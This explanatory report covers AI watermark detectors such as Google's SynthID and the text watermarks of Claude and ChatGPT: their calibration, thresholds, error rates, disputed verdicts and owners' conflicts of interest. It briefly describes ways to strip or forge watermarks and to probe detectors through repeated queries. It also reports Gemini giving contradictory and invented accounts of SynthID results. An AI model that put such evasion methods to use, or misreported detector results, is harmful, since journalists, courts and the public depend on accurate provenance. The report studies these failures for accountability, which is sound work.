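Susser and colleagues at Cornell University doubt that the detector is the most important thing to have access to. Most of the debate is about whether a particular item, such as an essay or photo, came from an AI. They think watermarks are poorly suited to that question because the evidence is statistical and people misread it. They would use watermarks to estimate how much of the content circulating on a platform or at a university is AI-generated, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease through a city.

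A widely available detector helps people who want to evade it, so an owner trying to catch individuals has a reason to restrict access. That reason is weaker when the aim is to measure how much content carries the watermark, because a few people removing their marks hardly affects the total, and fewer people bother when nobody risks punishment. Researchers measuring the total need a representative sample of the content, which only the platform has. A researcher who scrolls through a social network sees what its algorithm selects for one account.

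Measuring a total also makes weak detectors useful. If a share $p$ of the texts carries the mark, and the detector has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, it will flag a share $q = tp + f(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a text detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and the detector flags 5 percent of them. If it catches 39 percent of marked texts, the figure that Nemecek and colleagues found for short passages, then about 10.5 percent of the essays carry the mark. No single flag would be strong evidence against a student, but the university can use the total to estimate how many essays are marked.

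The estimate depends on the detector's error rates. If the detector actually catches 59 percent, the same result implies 6.9 percent. Susser and colleagues expect calibration to be largely built in, because the company that inserts the mark also detects it. That is more reasonable for the false positive rate than for the true positive rate, which depends on how students change a text after copying it.

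The university would also need someone to run 10,000 checks. Google's portal does not accept text, and it bans bulk checking of everything else. Even people who already have a good sample are therefore also limited by access to the detector, at least for now. An owner could ease this by accepting large batches and returning only the number of marked files. It would have to vet users or make the count slightly inexact, because an attacker could otherwise submit one altered picture with thousands of files known to be unmarked and learn from the total whether the detector still flags the picture.

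Platforms may not want to know how much of their content is AI-generated. Susser and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service, which might pay less in licensing if it carries AI-generated songs, while listeners and musicians would want to know how many there are. They expect AI companies to fight mandatory labels on individual items harder than a duty to publish totals, which makes totals the more achievable demand. Google is one of very few companies that have both a detector covering several AI companies and a huge collection of other people's pictures and videos. It could measure the share of new YouTube uploads that carry a mark, which would be more useful to researchers than its running count of marked files.

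## Who sets the threshold and who can dispute the verdict

Google sets the threshold that turns a SynthID score into an answer and does not publish it. The threshold determines how many genuine photos the detector wrongly flags and how many watermarked images it misses. Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong can take the dispute only to the company that issued it.

### From a score to a verdict

A raw score from a neural network means little by itself. A score of 4 could be strong evidence of a watermark in one version of a detector and weak evidence in the next. Gowal and colleagues give the score a meaning by comparing it with the scores of files whose status they already know. They hold back two collections of files, one unmarked and one marked, and use them to calibrate the detector after training. For a new file $x$ with score $f_0(x)$, they compute a p-value from each collection:

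$$\rho_0(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : f_0(x_i^{(0)}) \ge f_0(x)\}}{n+1} \qquad \rho_1(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : f_0(x_i^{(1)}) \le f_0(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The $n$ files $x_i^{(0)}$ are unmarked, the $n$ files $x_i^{(1)}$ are marked, and # means "the number of". So $\rho_0$ is roughly the share of unmarked files that score at least as high as the new file, and a tiny value is evidence of a mark. $\rho_1$ is roughly the share of marked files that score at least as low as the new file, and a tiny value is evidence that it has no mark. Statisticians call $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ conformal p-values.

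Suppose Google calibrates with 999 unmarked files and one of them scores as high as the new photo. Then $\rho_0$ is 2/1000, or 0.002. The detector reports a mark when $\rho_0$ is at or below its cut-off, so it will report one here if the cut-off is 0.01 but not if it is 0.001. The cut-off is also the highest false positive rate the owner will accept. With 999 files $\rho_0$ cannot fall below 0.001, so an owner who wants at most one false alarm in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 unmarked files.

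This method is useful because it works for any distribution of scores. Earlier methods often assumed that the bits a detector reads from an unmarked image behave like fair coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits usually don't. However, the guarantee holds only if the calibration files resemble the files that people upload, and Google picks the calibration files. If the collection has few scans of old prints, the guaranteed rate may not hold for those scans.

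The false positive rate is also an average. A detector could wrongly flag 10 percent of one kind of picture and make no errors on anything else. If that kind made up 1 percent of uploads, the overall false positive rate would be 0.1 percent, but people who take those pictures would still have one in ten wrongly flagged.

With two p-values, the detector can report a mark when $\rho_0$ is very small, report no mark when $\rho_1$ is very small, and abstain in between. The owner can then limit both kinds of error, but this leaves more files undecided. Identifying the company behind a mark requires another test with its own confidence level. Gowal and colleagues compute p-values for each bit of the payload and check which of the payloads in use fit the evidence. Heavy editing can leave several matches, so the number of matches is also a clue to tampering.

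### One file under three thresholds

In this invented example, unmarked files score 0 on average and marked files that someone has edited score 3. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | Verdict on a file that scores 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | about 75% | detected |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | about 46% | detected |
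| 3.72 | 0.01% | about 24% | not detected |

The file is the same in every row. Its verdict changes with a setting that the public cannot see.

The imaginary detector would score a random marked file higher than a random unmarked one about 98 percent of the time. Researchers call that figure the AUROC and often quote it. Gowal and colleagues consider it too insensitive for their purposes, because a detector that handles huge numbers of files has to run at a very low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the imaginary detector misses more than half of the marked files despite its high AUROC.

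The owner could also let the detector abstain, keeping the threshold of 3.09 for "detected", adding a lower one at 0.67 for "not detected", and returning "uncertain" for scores in between. The detector would then wrongly return "not detected" for only 1 percent of the marked files, but it would return "uncertain" for about 53 percent of them and about 25 percent of the unmarked ones. An owner might well hesitate to offer the public a tool that so often gives no verdict.

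Google's portal has no "uncertain" answer. Rijo reports that "not detected" means the system found no confident signal. Reporting borderline files as "not detected" protects people from false accusations but hides near misses from journalists who would want to investigate them.

### How many detections are false

The share of detections that are correct depends on both the false positive rate and how many of the files people check are marked. A false positive rate of 0.1 percent therefore doesn't mean that 99.9 percent of detections are correct.

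Take a million checks, about as many as Google handles in a day, and suppose that 1 percent of the files carry a mark. Let the detector have a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a true positive rate of 99 percent. It correctly flags 9,900 of the 10,000 marked files. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 990,000 unmarked ones. Of the 10,890 "detected" verdicts, about 9 percent are therefore wrong. In general, with a share $p$ of marked files, a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$:

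$$\text{share of detections that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + tp}$$

With the same detector, fewer than 1 percent of detections are wrong if one file in ten is marked, but about half are wrong if only one in a thousand is.

These rates are illustrative, and Google's real rates may be better or worse. People who check a picture usually have a reason to suspect it, so the share of checked files that are marked could be well above 1 percent. Google can estimate that share from the verdicts it issues, but outsiders have no comparable data.

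If the imaginary detector from the table checked the same million files, about 57 percent of its detections would be wrong at the lowest threshold, 18 percent at the middle one and 4 percent at the highest. A newspaper about to accuse someone of faking a photo would want the highest threshold, while someone looking for leads to investigate would accept more false alarms. Google has to choose one threshold for both, and its commercial interests may influence the choice.

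A photographer and an editor can reasonably care about different numbers when they look at the same verdict. The photographer wants to know how likely the detector is to flag a genuine photo, which is 0.1 percent in the million-check example. The editor wants to know how likely a flagged photo is to be genuine, which is 9 percent. An editor who mistakes the 0.1 percent for the chance that the accusation is wrong will be far too confident in it.

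OpenAI had a similar worry about text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, one reason it gave in 2024 for withholding its text watermark was that even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text at scale.

### Why the detector can change and the encoder cannot

Marks already in circulation are permanent, so Gowal and colleagues let the encoder determine the version of the whole system. If an encoder has a weakness, every file it marked keeps that weakness. Google can update the detector at any time, or change only the calibration files, which is useful when the mix of uploads shifts or a small problem appears that doesn't justify a new model.

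This flexibility is good engineering because it lets Google respond to a new attack on the day somebody discovers it. But it also means that the portal could clear a photo in October and flag the same photo in December without malfunctioning either time.

Old encoder versions add to the problem, because each extra version Google has to look for adds another chance of a false alarm on an unmarked file. If Google ran four detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and independent errors, the combined rate would be about 0.4 percent. Google could make each detector stricter, but would then miss more marked files. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that multiple versions complicate the decision and that one version can inherit another's vulnerabilities.

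### What outsiders can test

Nemecek and colleagues wrote their study after users of Claude objected to its text watermark in August 2026. Different users complained that the mark damaged the writing, secretly identified them, was useless because anyone could remove it, or was impossible to escape. Anthropic denied that the mark harmed quality or identified anyone, and said it would survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. The researchers sorted the claims on both sides by what it would take to settle them.

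| What it would take | Examples of claims | Evidence that would settle them |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens; the published method does not harm quality | Inspecting Claude's text; running the open-source code |
| Help from the company | Claude's own watermark does not harm quality; it survives light editing | Matched outputs with and without the mark; a detector that returns a score |
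| Institutions that don't exist yet | The mark does, or does not, identify users | An independent audit of how the company assigns keys |

Outsiders could check only one claim about Claude itself, the absence of hidden characters, and Anthropic's statement held up. The false positive rate across the whole public falls between the last two groups, because knowing it would require the company to disclose its calibration and somebody to report the errors at that scale.

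The researchers ran the open-source SynthID-Text code on the models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B to test the claims that public tools could settle. They asked each model 500 open-ended questions and collected three answers to each: one with a watermark, one without it but with the same random seed, and one without it and with a different seed. The last answer served as a control, because two unwatermarked answers to the same question also differ.

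The watermark had no measurable effect on prose beyond what a new seed would cause. It changed perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another model, by 0.3 percent on average, while a new seed alone changed it by 1.5 percent on Llama. A language model judging blind preferred the watermarked answer 50.1 percent of the time on Gemma and 51.5 percent on Llama, both well within the 45 to 55 percent range the researchers had agreed in advance to treat as equal.

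The results for code were less clear. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8 percent of the time with the watermark and 61.4 percent without it. Llama's passed 60.7 percent of the time with the watermark and 63.8 percent without it. The control showed no similar drop, so the watermark probably lowered Llama's pass rate slightly. The margin of error also extends slightly past the five-point difference the researchers had set as their limit.

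The detector missed more than 40 percent of marked prose passages even at 400 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.78 for one model's prose and 0.82 for the other's, but only 0.55 and 0.57 for code, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers set a separate threshold for each passage length, and a detector in actual use could do the same by counting tokens. An image detector cannot determine which edits a picture has undergone, so Gowal and colleagues argue for testing it with a single threshold across all edits.

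Nemecek and colleagues caution that these results apply to the watermarking method, not to any company's deployment of it. Anthropic could run the watermark at a different strength, skip predictable passages or use a better detector, and outsiders can't see which. The study therefore weakens the complaint that this kind of watermark ruins prose, but it cannot confirm Anthropic's assurance about Claude.

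Google's own image benchmark measured the partner variant, SynthID-O, not the public portal. After edits of random strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98 percent of marked images, compared with 90.62 percent for the best rival. The gap was widest for the harshest combinations of edits, at 98.06 percent to 55.96 percent.

Those numbers are impressive, and they are good evidence that SynthID-O withstands ordinary editing better than the alternatives tested. But Google's team also chose the 30 edits and their strengths, and it trains its detector to withstand a wide range of edits, probably including many of the same ones. The team set the false positive rate at 0.1 percent for the test, so that figure doesn't show how often the portal flags genuine photos from the public. The portal's query limits make that hard for anyone outside Google to measure.

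### Conflicting answers about one photograph

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the arrest of civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in which she appeared to be crying. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Fortune (2026) also reported that the White House's version was an altered copy. It was unclear whether someone had used Google's AI to alter it.

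Reporters uploaded three files to the Gemini app: the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's photo. Gemini replied that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the White House picture and its cropped copy, while Noem's photo appeared to be the original. The Intercept (2026) published a story based on that answer.

Google then told the reporters that it could not reproduce Gemini's first answer, according to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026). The reporters tried again with the White House picture, and Gemini called it "an authentic photograph" without mentioning SynthID. Less than an hour later they ran a third check, and Gemini cited SynthID and concluded that Google's AI had not made the picture. A Google spokesperson, Katelin Jabbari, said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy. The reporters had not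 kept the exact wording of their first prompt, but they supplied the files and described the prompt so that Google could search its logs. Jabbari's last reply was "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

The Intercept could not tell whether SynthID had first found a mark that wasn't there or later missed one that was. It is also possible that the detector was consistent and the chatbot misreported its results. That seems most likely to me, because a fixed detector gives the same file practically the same score every time, and Google would have had to change something within hours to reverse the verdict. Gemini's first answer also included the claim that technical markers showed the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance". A watermark does not record what someone changed, so at least that part must have come from the chatbot.

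Later failures make this explanation more plausible. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Gemini was giving different verdicts on one video. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, describes how the site traced the cause. Schenk made one photo and one video of a real person, generated a matching pair with Gemini, and opened four chats, each with one real file and one generated file in varying order. In all four, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when asked about the second. A real video uploaded after a generated one came back as marked, and a generated video uploaded after a real one came back as clean. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. This shows that the chatbot could attach a verdict to the wrong picture, though it doesn't neatly explain the White House case, where Gemini gave different answers about files in the same batch.

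Even a correct detection can lead to a wrong answer. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) asked Gemini about a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Google's tools had generated the whole image, but Gemini replied that someone had added Grimace to a real photo of the two men.

Google's portal gives its verdict without a chatbot's commentary, but it has also had problems. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the portal opened to the public, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images said they weren't. Their denials are not proof, since a phone or editing program may apply AI without its owner noticing. But Google updated the tool after the investigation, which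 suggests that the fault was at least partly its own.

### How someone can contest a verdict

So far, the people who have got Google to look into a wrong answer are journalists and fact-checkers. Lead Stories used the feedback button in Gemini and looked for someone at Google through a mutual contact. On 16 July a Google representative confirmed by email that the company had fixed the fault. The Intercept had the attention of Google's press office but got no explanation. Google has announced no formal procedure for a photographer who loses a commission because the portal flagged a genuine picture.

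Nemecek and colleagues expect Anthropic to calibrate the detector for Claude's text watermark and to rule on disputes about its results. If the detector wrongly flagged a student's essay, the student could challenge the result only with Anthropic's help.

Uploading the file again does not help, because an unchanged detector will repeat its mistake. A second checking site may not give an independent opinion either. If Google's portal attributes a picture to OpenAI, the picture's owner can try OpenAI's site, but both sites may use the same detector. The best defence is evidence that does not depend on watermarks, such as the original camera file, other shots from the same minute, or a witness. Reporters knew that the White House picture was false from this kind of evidence, because they had Noem's version and Levy Armstrong's lawyer had been at the arrest.

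A fair appeal would need a record of the original check. Google keeps only a media signature, and only for 24 hours. This is good for privacy, but if a person complains a week later, Google may be unable to connect the complaint to a particular check, and it may also have updated the detector by then. Google could solve this without keeping anyone's pictures by giving each user a signed receipt with the date, the detector's version and the p-value. An examiner could then run the same version on the user's copy of the file.

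The person who examines a disputed verdict should not work for Google. Nemecek and colleagues call for published error rates at stated thresholds and a way to dispute an attribution that does not run through the vendor alone. They also suggest giving accredited parties access to scores. The detector already computes a score, so they consider returning it a product decision. Owners have a reason to keep exact scores from the public, since an attacker could use them to see which edits weaken a watermark, but that reason is much weaker for a handful of vetted examiners.

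Some disputes would remain even with a perfect detector. If a student wrote an essay and asked Claude to polish the grammar, the watermark may be real and the accusation of cheating still unfair. Published false positive rates do not cover this case, because researchers measure them on text with no watermark. An examiner who confirmed that the watermark was genuine would not settle who wrote the essay either. The student has to persuade the university, which sees only the detector's result, "detected".

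## When a company gains by confirming or denying an output

The company that rules on a disputed file may profit from ruling one way. Google has the widest conflict of interest of any detector owner, because it makes AI content, distributes other people's content, offers detection to businesses and judges its competitors' output.

### Google's conflict of interest

Google makes AI images and videos, and would rather not see its name on a harmful fake. It also owns YouTube and a search engine, and may prefer that viewers and advertisers not know how much of what they see came from AI. Its cloud division is testing a detection service with selected business customers, and that service would be harder to sell if the free portal did everything a business needed. The public can also use the portal to find out which files came from OpenAI, whose products compete directly with Google's.

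Google still has a strong reason to keep the detector accurate for its own use. Gowal and colleagues expect companies to run detectors on most of what people share on the web, including for search and for collecting data to train new models. A detector that missed watermarks would be little use for either. The conflict therefore mainly affects what Google tells other people. Since nobody else sees the score, Google could get an accurate result and report a different one to the public.

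OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrower conflict of interest. Their detectors report only their own marks, so the companies can't use these detectors to blame a rival, but they too may want to disown a harmful output.

Nobody has documented a case in which a company knowingly gave a false verdict about a watermark. The known wrong answers, including Gemini's contradictory ones about the White House photo, are consistent with ordinary faults. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of good conduct, though, because a dishonest "not detected" looks the same from outside as an honest one. The cases below are hypothetical and describe what a watermark's owner could do and how outsiders could catch it.

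### A harmful output

Suppose someone uses Google's tools to make a fake photo of an explosion at a power station, and the photo causes a panic. Google gains if its portal returns "not detected", while investigators and the power company need the true answer.

Google could hide the mark by programming the portal to return "not detected" for this picture and close copies of it. That would be easier than raising the threshold, which would change the verdicts on many other files. Google could also hide the mark without saying anything false if heavy compression had left the score just below the threshold. The portal would then return "not detected" anyway, and Google could decline to tell reporters how close the score was.

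Reporters who had checked the photo in the first hour could expose a special rule, because they would have seen the portal return "detected". A screenshot of that result is easy to fake, so a digitally signed result would be much better evidence. The EU's voluntary transparency code, which about 190 organisations have signed, calls for such results. People could also upload cropped and compressed copies of the photo. If some of those came back "detected" and the clean original did not, Google would have trouble explaining why, since cropping a picture doesn't add a watermark.

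The choice of calibration files is harder to catch. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated a simplified text watermark and calibrated its detector on unedited text. On unedited text, the detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in about 10 percent of marked documents, the rate they had allowed. When they replaced 15 percent of the words at random, that rate rose to between 80 and 99.8 percent, depending on the documents' length and predictability. An owner who wanted fewer awkward detections could calibrate on unedited files and call it normal practice, and an honest owner could do the same by mistake. The simulation covers only text, and the effect on an image detector could be much smaller, but in either case outsiders would need to know which edits the calibration files include.

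### A flattering output

Suppose a picture made with Google's tools wins a photography prize. Google gains by confirming that it detected its watermark in the picture. If it announced results like this one and stayed silent about embarrassing ones, every statement would be true, but the public would get a distorted idea of how people use the tools. A written policy on when the company comments on individual files would make this selection visible, because reporters could ask for the same service when a file was harmful.

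The company could also claim too much credit. Anthropic now tells users that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" evidence of where a text came from. A novelist who asked Claude to translate a finished book could reasonably object if Anthropic presented the translation as Claude's novel.

A version of this incentive exists in sales to businesses. Susser and colleagues expect companies that pay for AI tools to welcome watermarks, because they want to know how much their staff use them. But the provider may hesitate to reveal that its product is underused. If it also runs the detector, it gains from a low detection threshold, since every false alarm looks like usage. A customer could test for this by submitting a few thousand documents that its staff wrote before the tool existed. Any detection would be false, and the customer could compare the false alarm rate with what the provider had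 promised.

### A rival's embarrassing output

When a fake photo humiliates a head of state, Google gains if the portal attributes it to OpenAI, and OpenAI gains if the portal finds nothing. Editing damages the payload, which identifies the company, so the portal sometimes has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to name anyone. Google could take advantage of this without inventing a mark, by naming OpenAI on weaker evidence than it required for naming itself.

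Researchers could test for such a bias without special access by generating equal numbers of pictures with Google's and OpenAI's tools, applying identical edits, and comparing how often the portal named the right company. If the true rates were 99 percent for one company and 95 percent for the other, a test with about 280 pictures from each would detect the gap roughly four times in five, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the portal allowed ten image checks per person a day, as the Gemini app does, ten volunteers could finish in six days. Google would have to explain such a gap, but the gap would not prove bias, because the watermark might survive editing better in one company's pictures.

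A company can misattribute a rival's work without bad intent. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) describes a classifier built to recognise pictures from the company's own DALL·E 3 model. It correctly identified about 98 percent of them, but it also flagged about 5 to 10 percent of pictures from other companies' models. The classifier did not rely on a watermark, and its mistakes made OpenAI look responsible for other companies' pictures. A few wrong attributions are poor evidence of malice, but a lasting pattern in the owner's favour would be much better evidence.

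For now, Google has a reason to avoid this kind of misuse, because it wants SynthID to become a standard. If Google falsely blamed OpenAI for an output, OpenAI could dispute the claim using its own detector and records of what its tools produced, and other companies would hesitate to join.

### A lawsuit that depends on origin

Liability for an image can depend on which company's model made it. Suppose a cartoonist sues Google for copyright infringement over an image that the cartoonist believes came from Google's model. Google would gain from a watermark check that returned "not detected", and almost as much from "inconclusive", because a claimant usually has to prove the facts behind a claim.

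In a defamation case, Google could want the opposite answer. If a photographer sued because the portal had labelled a genuine picture as AI-made, Google would gain from standing by its "detected" result, even if a newer version of the detector no longer found the watermark.

In both cases Google would have the keys, the scores and the old versions of the detector, and it could resist handing them over by arguing that disclosure would help attackers. That argument would be useful to Google because it would have some merit. A court can respond by ordering the company to preserve the version it used, letting a neutral expert run that version in confidence, and having engineers questioned under oath. Susser and colleagues see trials as one of the few settings equipped for watermark evidence, since each side can call experts to dispute what a result means.

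Even a correct detection result would settle only part of such a case. Anthropic tells its customers that a watermark does not change who owns an output or who is legally responsible for it.

### An adopter that leaves

If OpenAI switched to another watermark, Google could stop looking for SynthID in OpenAI's old pictures. Google would have honest reasons to stop, since checking for each old version takes more computing and adds false alarms. But retiring OpenAI's version would also punish OpenAI for leaving and warn other partners against leaving.

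OpenAI might not mind if Google retired its detector. If OpenAI depended on that detector, it could no longer trace its old files, but the public could no longer trace harmful pictures back to OpenAI either. The two companies could therefore agree on a retirement that suited them both but left journalists, courts and historians unable to trace old files. A false "detected" is less likely in this case, unless Google kept attributing files to OpenAI after OpenAI could no longer check them.

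Anyone who saved a few hundred marked pictures in 2026, along with the portal's verdicts, could upload them again each year and find out if the company had quietly retired the mark. Delbianco and colleagues propose that detector services publish retirement notices, which would let users distinguish "we no longer look for this mark" from "we looked and found nothing".

### Forgery as an accusation and as an excuse

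Forgery means making a detector report a company's watermark on content that the company's model did not produce. Gowal and colleagues list it among an attacker's main aims, because it can attach a company's name to incriminating material. An extremist group could put Google's watermark on a hateful picture, and Google's own portal would then wrongly report that Google's model had made it.

The possibility of forgery also gives Google an excuse to deny that its AI made a picture when it did. If someone finds Google's watermark on such a picture after it has caused harm, Google can suggest that the mark is forged. This excuse becomes more believable as Google adds partners, because more people can then forge the mark. An encoder like SynthID's accepts any finished picture, including a real photograph, so every partner that has one could mark pictures that no AI made.

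Suppose that 1,000 harmful pictures carried Google's watermark in a year and that outsiders had forged 20 of them. If Google denied making any of the 1,000, it would be right 2 percent of the time, and nobody could tell from its denials which 20 were forged. To be credible, Google would have to admit to making some embarrassing pictures and, when it disowned others, give reasons that somebody else could check. The real proportion of forgeries depends on how hard forgery is, which outsiders can't estimate well.

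Gowal and colleagues describe a second check that could provide such reasons. When a model makes an image, the company stores a fingerprint of it, a short numerical summary that still matches after ordinary edits. The company treats a mark as genuine only if the payload is right and the image matches a stored fingerprint. A real photo marked by a forger would fail the second test. Fingerprints are more prone to false matches than to missed matches, so they make up for some of the watermark's weaknesses.

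But the database would also strengthen a company's denial, because only the company can search it. Gowal and colleagues say that a company has to limit how long it keeps fingerprints, because storage is expensive and false matches multiply as the collection grows. After that period, a search finds no match for a genuine picture, just as it finds none for a forged one. The company could then truthfully say "We have no record of making this," but the statement would be almost worthless as evidence. An examiner would need to know when the company deletes its records and, if possible, when somebody first posted the picture.

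### What customers think of being marked

Companies have considered their customers' dislike of watermarks when deciding whether to mark content. OpenAI is the best-documented example. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reports that by August 2024 the company had had a text watermark and a matching detector ready for about a year, and its staff disagreed about releasing them. Supporters thought releasing them was the responsible thing to do, but it could cost the company money.

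OpenAI surveyed the public about an AI detection tool in April 2023. People around the world favoured the tool by four to one, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's internal documents, quoted in Willison (2024). ChatGPT users were warier in a separate survey, where 69 percent expected such technology to lead to false accusations and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

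According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), OpenAI confirmed the watermark's existence only after the Journal's story, and it gave other reasons for holding it back. It described the method as highly accurate and resistant to small changes, including paraphrasing. But people could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI worried about false positives at scale, and also that the mark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It said it had put images and audio first because it considered them riskier.

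These objections are serious, and none of them concerns lost customers. But OpenAI later began watermarking text without having solved the main one. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the new system is called textGrain. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) noted that editing could still weaken the mark in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still described text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

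The law had changed in the meantime, and OpenAI marks text in ChatGPT and Codex only in the EU, where the law applies. API customers elsewhere can choose to have their text marked. A company afraid of losing users would behave this way, but so would one that thought the mark did little good, so the survey makes the commercial motive plausible without showing that it was decisive.

Anthropic had already seen how users react when a company watermarks text. It applied the watermark to Claude worldwide in August 2026, because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe, and users could not turn it off. According to Nemecek and colleagues, thousands of people were arguing about it online within days. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a tool that promised to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 stars, a form of endorsement, within a week, although nobody had published evidence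 that it worked.

Some people who objected had nothing to hide. Axios, in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), warned that communications staff who used Claude only to tidy, translate or format a press release could end up with an AI signature on their own writing. Other users admitted that they didn't want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out they had used Claude, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic explains its watermark system as some Claude users loudly revolt*.

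Some users cancelled their subscriptions, but Anthropic said that cancellations had not risen since the announcement. Subscription Insider, in *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark*, also saw no evidence of a material loss of customers. This looks much milder than the threat in OpenAI's survey, even though dissatisfied users could switch to OpenAI, which did not announce its own text marking until October. However, only Anthropic has the cancellation figures, and it has an interest in calling them normal.

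The backlash matters for detection because many paying customers would prefer a detector that misses their text. A company can add a watermark to satisfy the people who want its output marked, and make the watermark hard for anyone outside the company to find to satisfy these customers.

### Why a weak detector can suit its owner

The EU's transparency code lets a signatory restrict access to a text detector that is unreliable enough to mislead people. The company must still give useful access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and it may keep the restriction only until reliable detection becomes established.

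This rule is sensible because a bad detector in the hands of every teacher would lead to false accusations. But Delbianco and colleagues point out that it can reward failure, since a company may keep an unreliable detector restricted but may lose that freedom if it improves the detector. The company also influences the detector's reliability through its decisions about development and testing.

A company's interest in the result could affect detection even without sabotage. The company could assign few engineers to the detector, or postpone calibration for edited text and for languages other than English, and each decision would look like normal budgeting.

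Detection is technically difficult, so it is hard to tell whether a company is acting on its incentive or struggling with a real technical problem. In the simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, the detector recognised only 24 percent of marked 200-token documents after a tenth of the words had been changed, and it left about two thirds undecided. The code expects companies to mark free-form text above that length.

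Both companies that have recently begun marking text currently limit who can use their detectors. OpenAI is starting with researchers. Anthropic has opened its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU, and to some business customers. It plans to widen access.

The independent researchers on Anthropic's list could do the most to reveal whether the company is neglecting its detector. They could run a published detector for the same family of watermark on an open model, measure how well it works on short and edited passages, and compare that with Anthropic's results on similar text. A large and lasting gap would suggest neglect, although differences between the models could explain a small one. The test would work only if Anthropic allowed enough checks and let the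 researchers publish the results.

### What restrains an owner

Reputation is the broadest restraint. A watermark is valuable only if people believe the detector's verdicts, and Google could lose partners as well as public trust if a single leaked email showed that it had ordered a false "not detected" result. Reputation does less to prevent subtler misuse, because a company could describe, for example, a self-serving choice of calibration files as an engineering decision.

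Adopters with their own detection tools can publicly contradict Google. OpenAI lets organisations apply for higher API limits, so a news agency could run OpenAI's check on every picture that Google's portal had attributed to OpenAI. Disagreement would be informative, but agreement would mean less if both tools rely on the same Google detector. Apple's customers have no second result to compare with Google's.

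Signed metadata is more independent evidence, because users can verify it without Google's help. If Google's portal returned "not detected" for a picture with a valid OpenAI signature, the portal probably missed the watermark or misreported the result. The signature would also undermine a claim by OpenAI that someone had forged the watermark, because the forger would also have needed OpenAI's signing key.

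Metadata protects people from a false "not detected" much better than from a false "detected". Files lose their metadata so easily that a missing signature is almost no evidence. A photographer with a genuine picture can't refute a false "detected" from Google by pointing out that the file has no Google signature, although a signature from the camera would help. The group that decides which signers a tool trusts also has power over this evidence, because a signature counts for less once the signer's certificate has been revoked.

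A company faces the greatest legal risk when it makes a false statement about someone who can afford to sue. OpenAI could sue Google over a damaging attribution, and the case might reveal the detection scores and internal messages. A false "not detected" about Google's own output is less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because the people it harms may never learn that the output carried a watermark.

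## Whether a detector can be opened without breaking the watermark

If anyone could run Google's detector on their own computer, Google could not hide a "detected" result or quietly stop looking for a former partner's watermarks. But owners have a serious reason to keep their detectors closed, because a detector that helps a journalist find a watermark can also help an attacker remove or forge one. How much it helps the attacker depends on what the detector reveals, and nobody had measured this systematically for text until October 2026.

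### The case for secrecy

In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) named the problem that detection tools become easier to evade as they become easier to get. They worked through it with ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, machine learning research and human rights work, and ranked five ways of exposing a detector. From most to least exposed, a developer can release the trained detector, let anyone query it almost without limit, publish the design but not the trained version, let vetted users query it, or keep it in-house. They expect determined adversaries to defeat any detector that the public can download or query without limit. Trusted partners, however, can share results with each other with little downside.

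SynthID falls at more than one point on this scale. Google has published the design of its text watermark but kept the key secret. Google's image portal is between unlimited and vetted queries, because almost anyone can use it but only a limited number of times a day.

Leibowicz and colleagues, writing about software that looks for visual flaws in deepfakes, saw watermarks as a partial solution because a program can find a deliberate signal far more easily than an accidental flaw. But someone who learns how a watermark detector works may be able to forge the mark as well as get a fake past the detector, a risk that flaw detectors don't carry.

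Some security researchers object that secrecy only hides weaknesses, and that publishing attacks is the best way to get stronger systems. Leibowicz and colleagues reply that fraud prevention has often needed a period of obscurity. But they don't favour complete secrecy, because if too few people have a detector, fewer researchers improve it and most of the people who need it go without. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", in which a few trusted groups get the strongest detectors, civil society organisations vet journalists and give them access to weaker ones, and the most harmful cases can be passed up to the stronger detectors.

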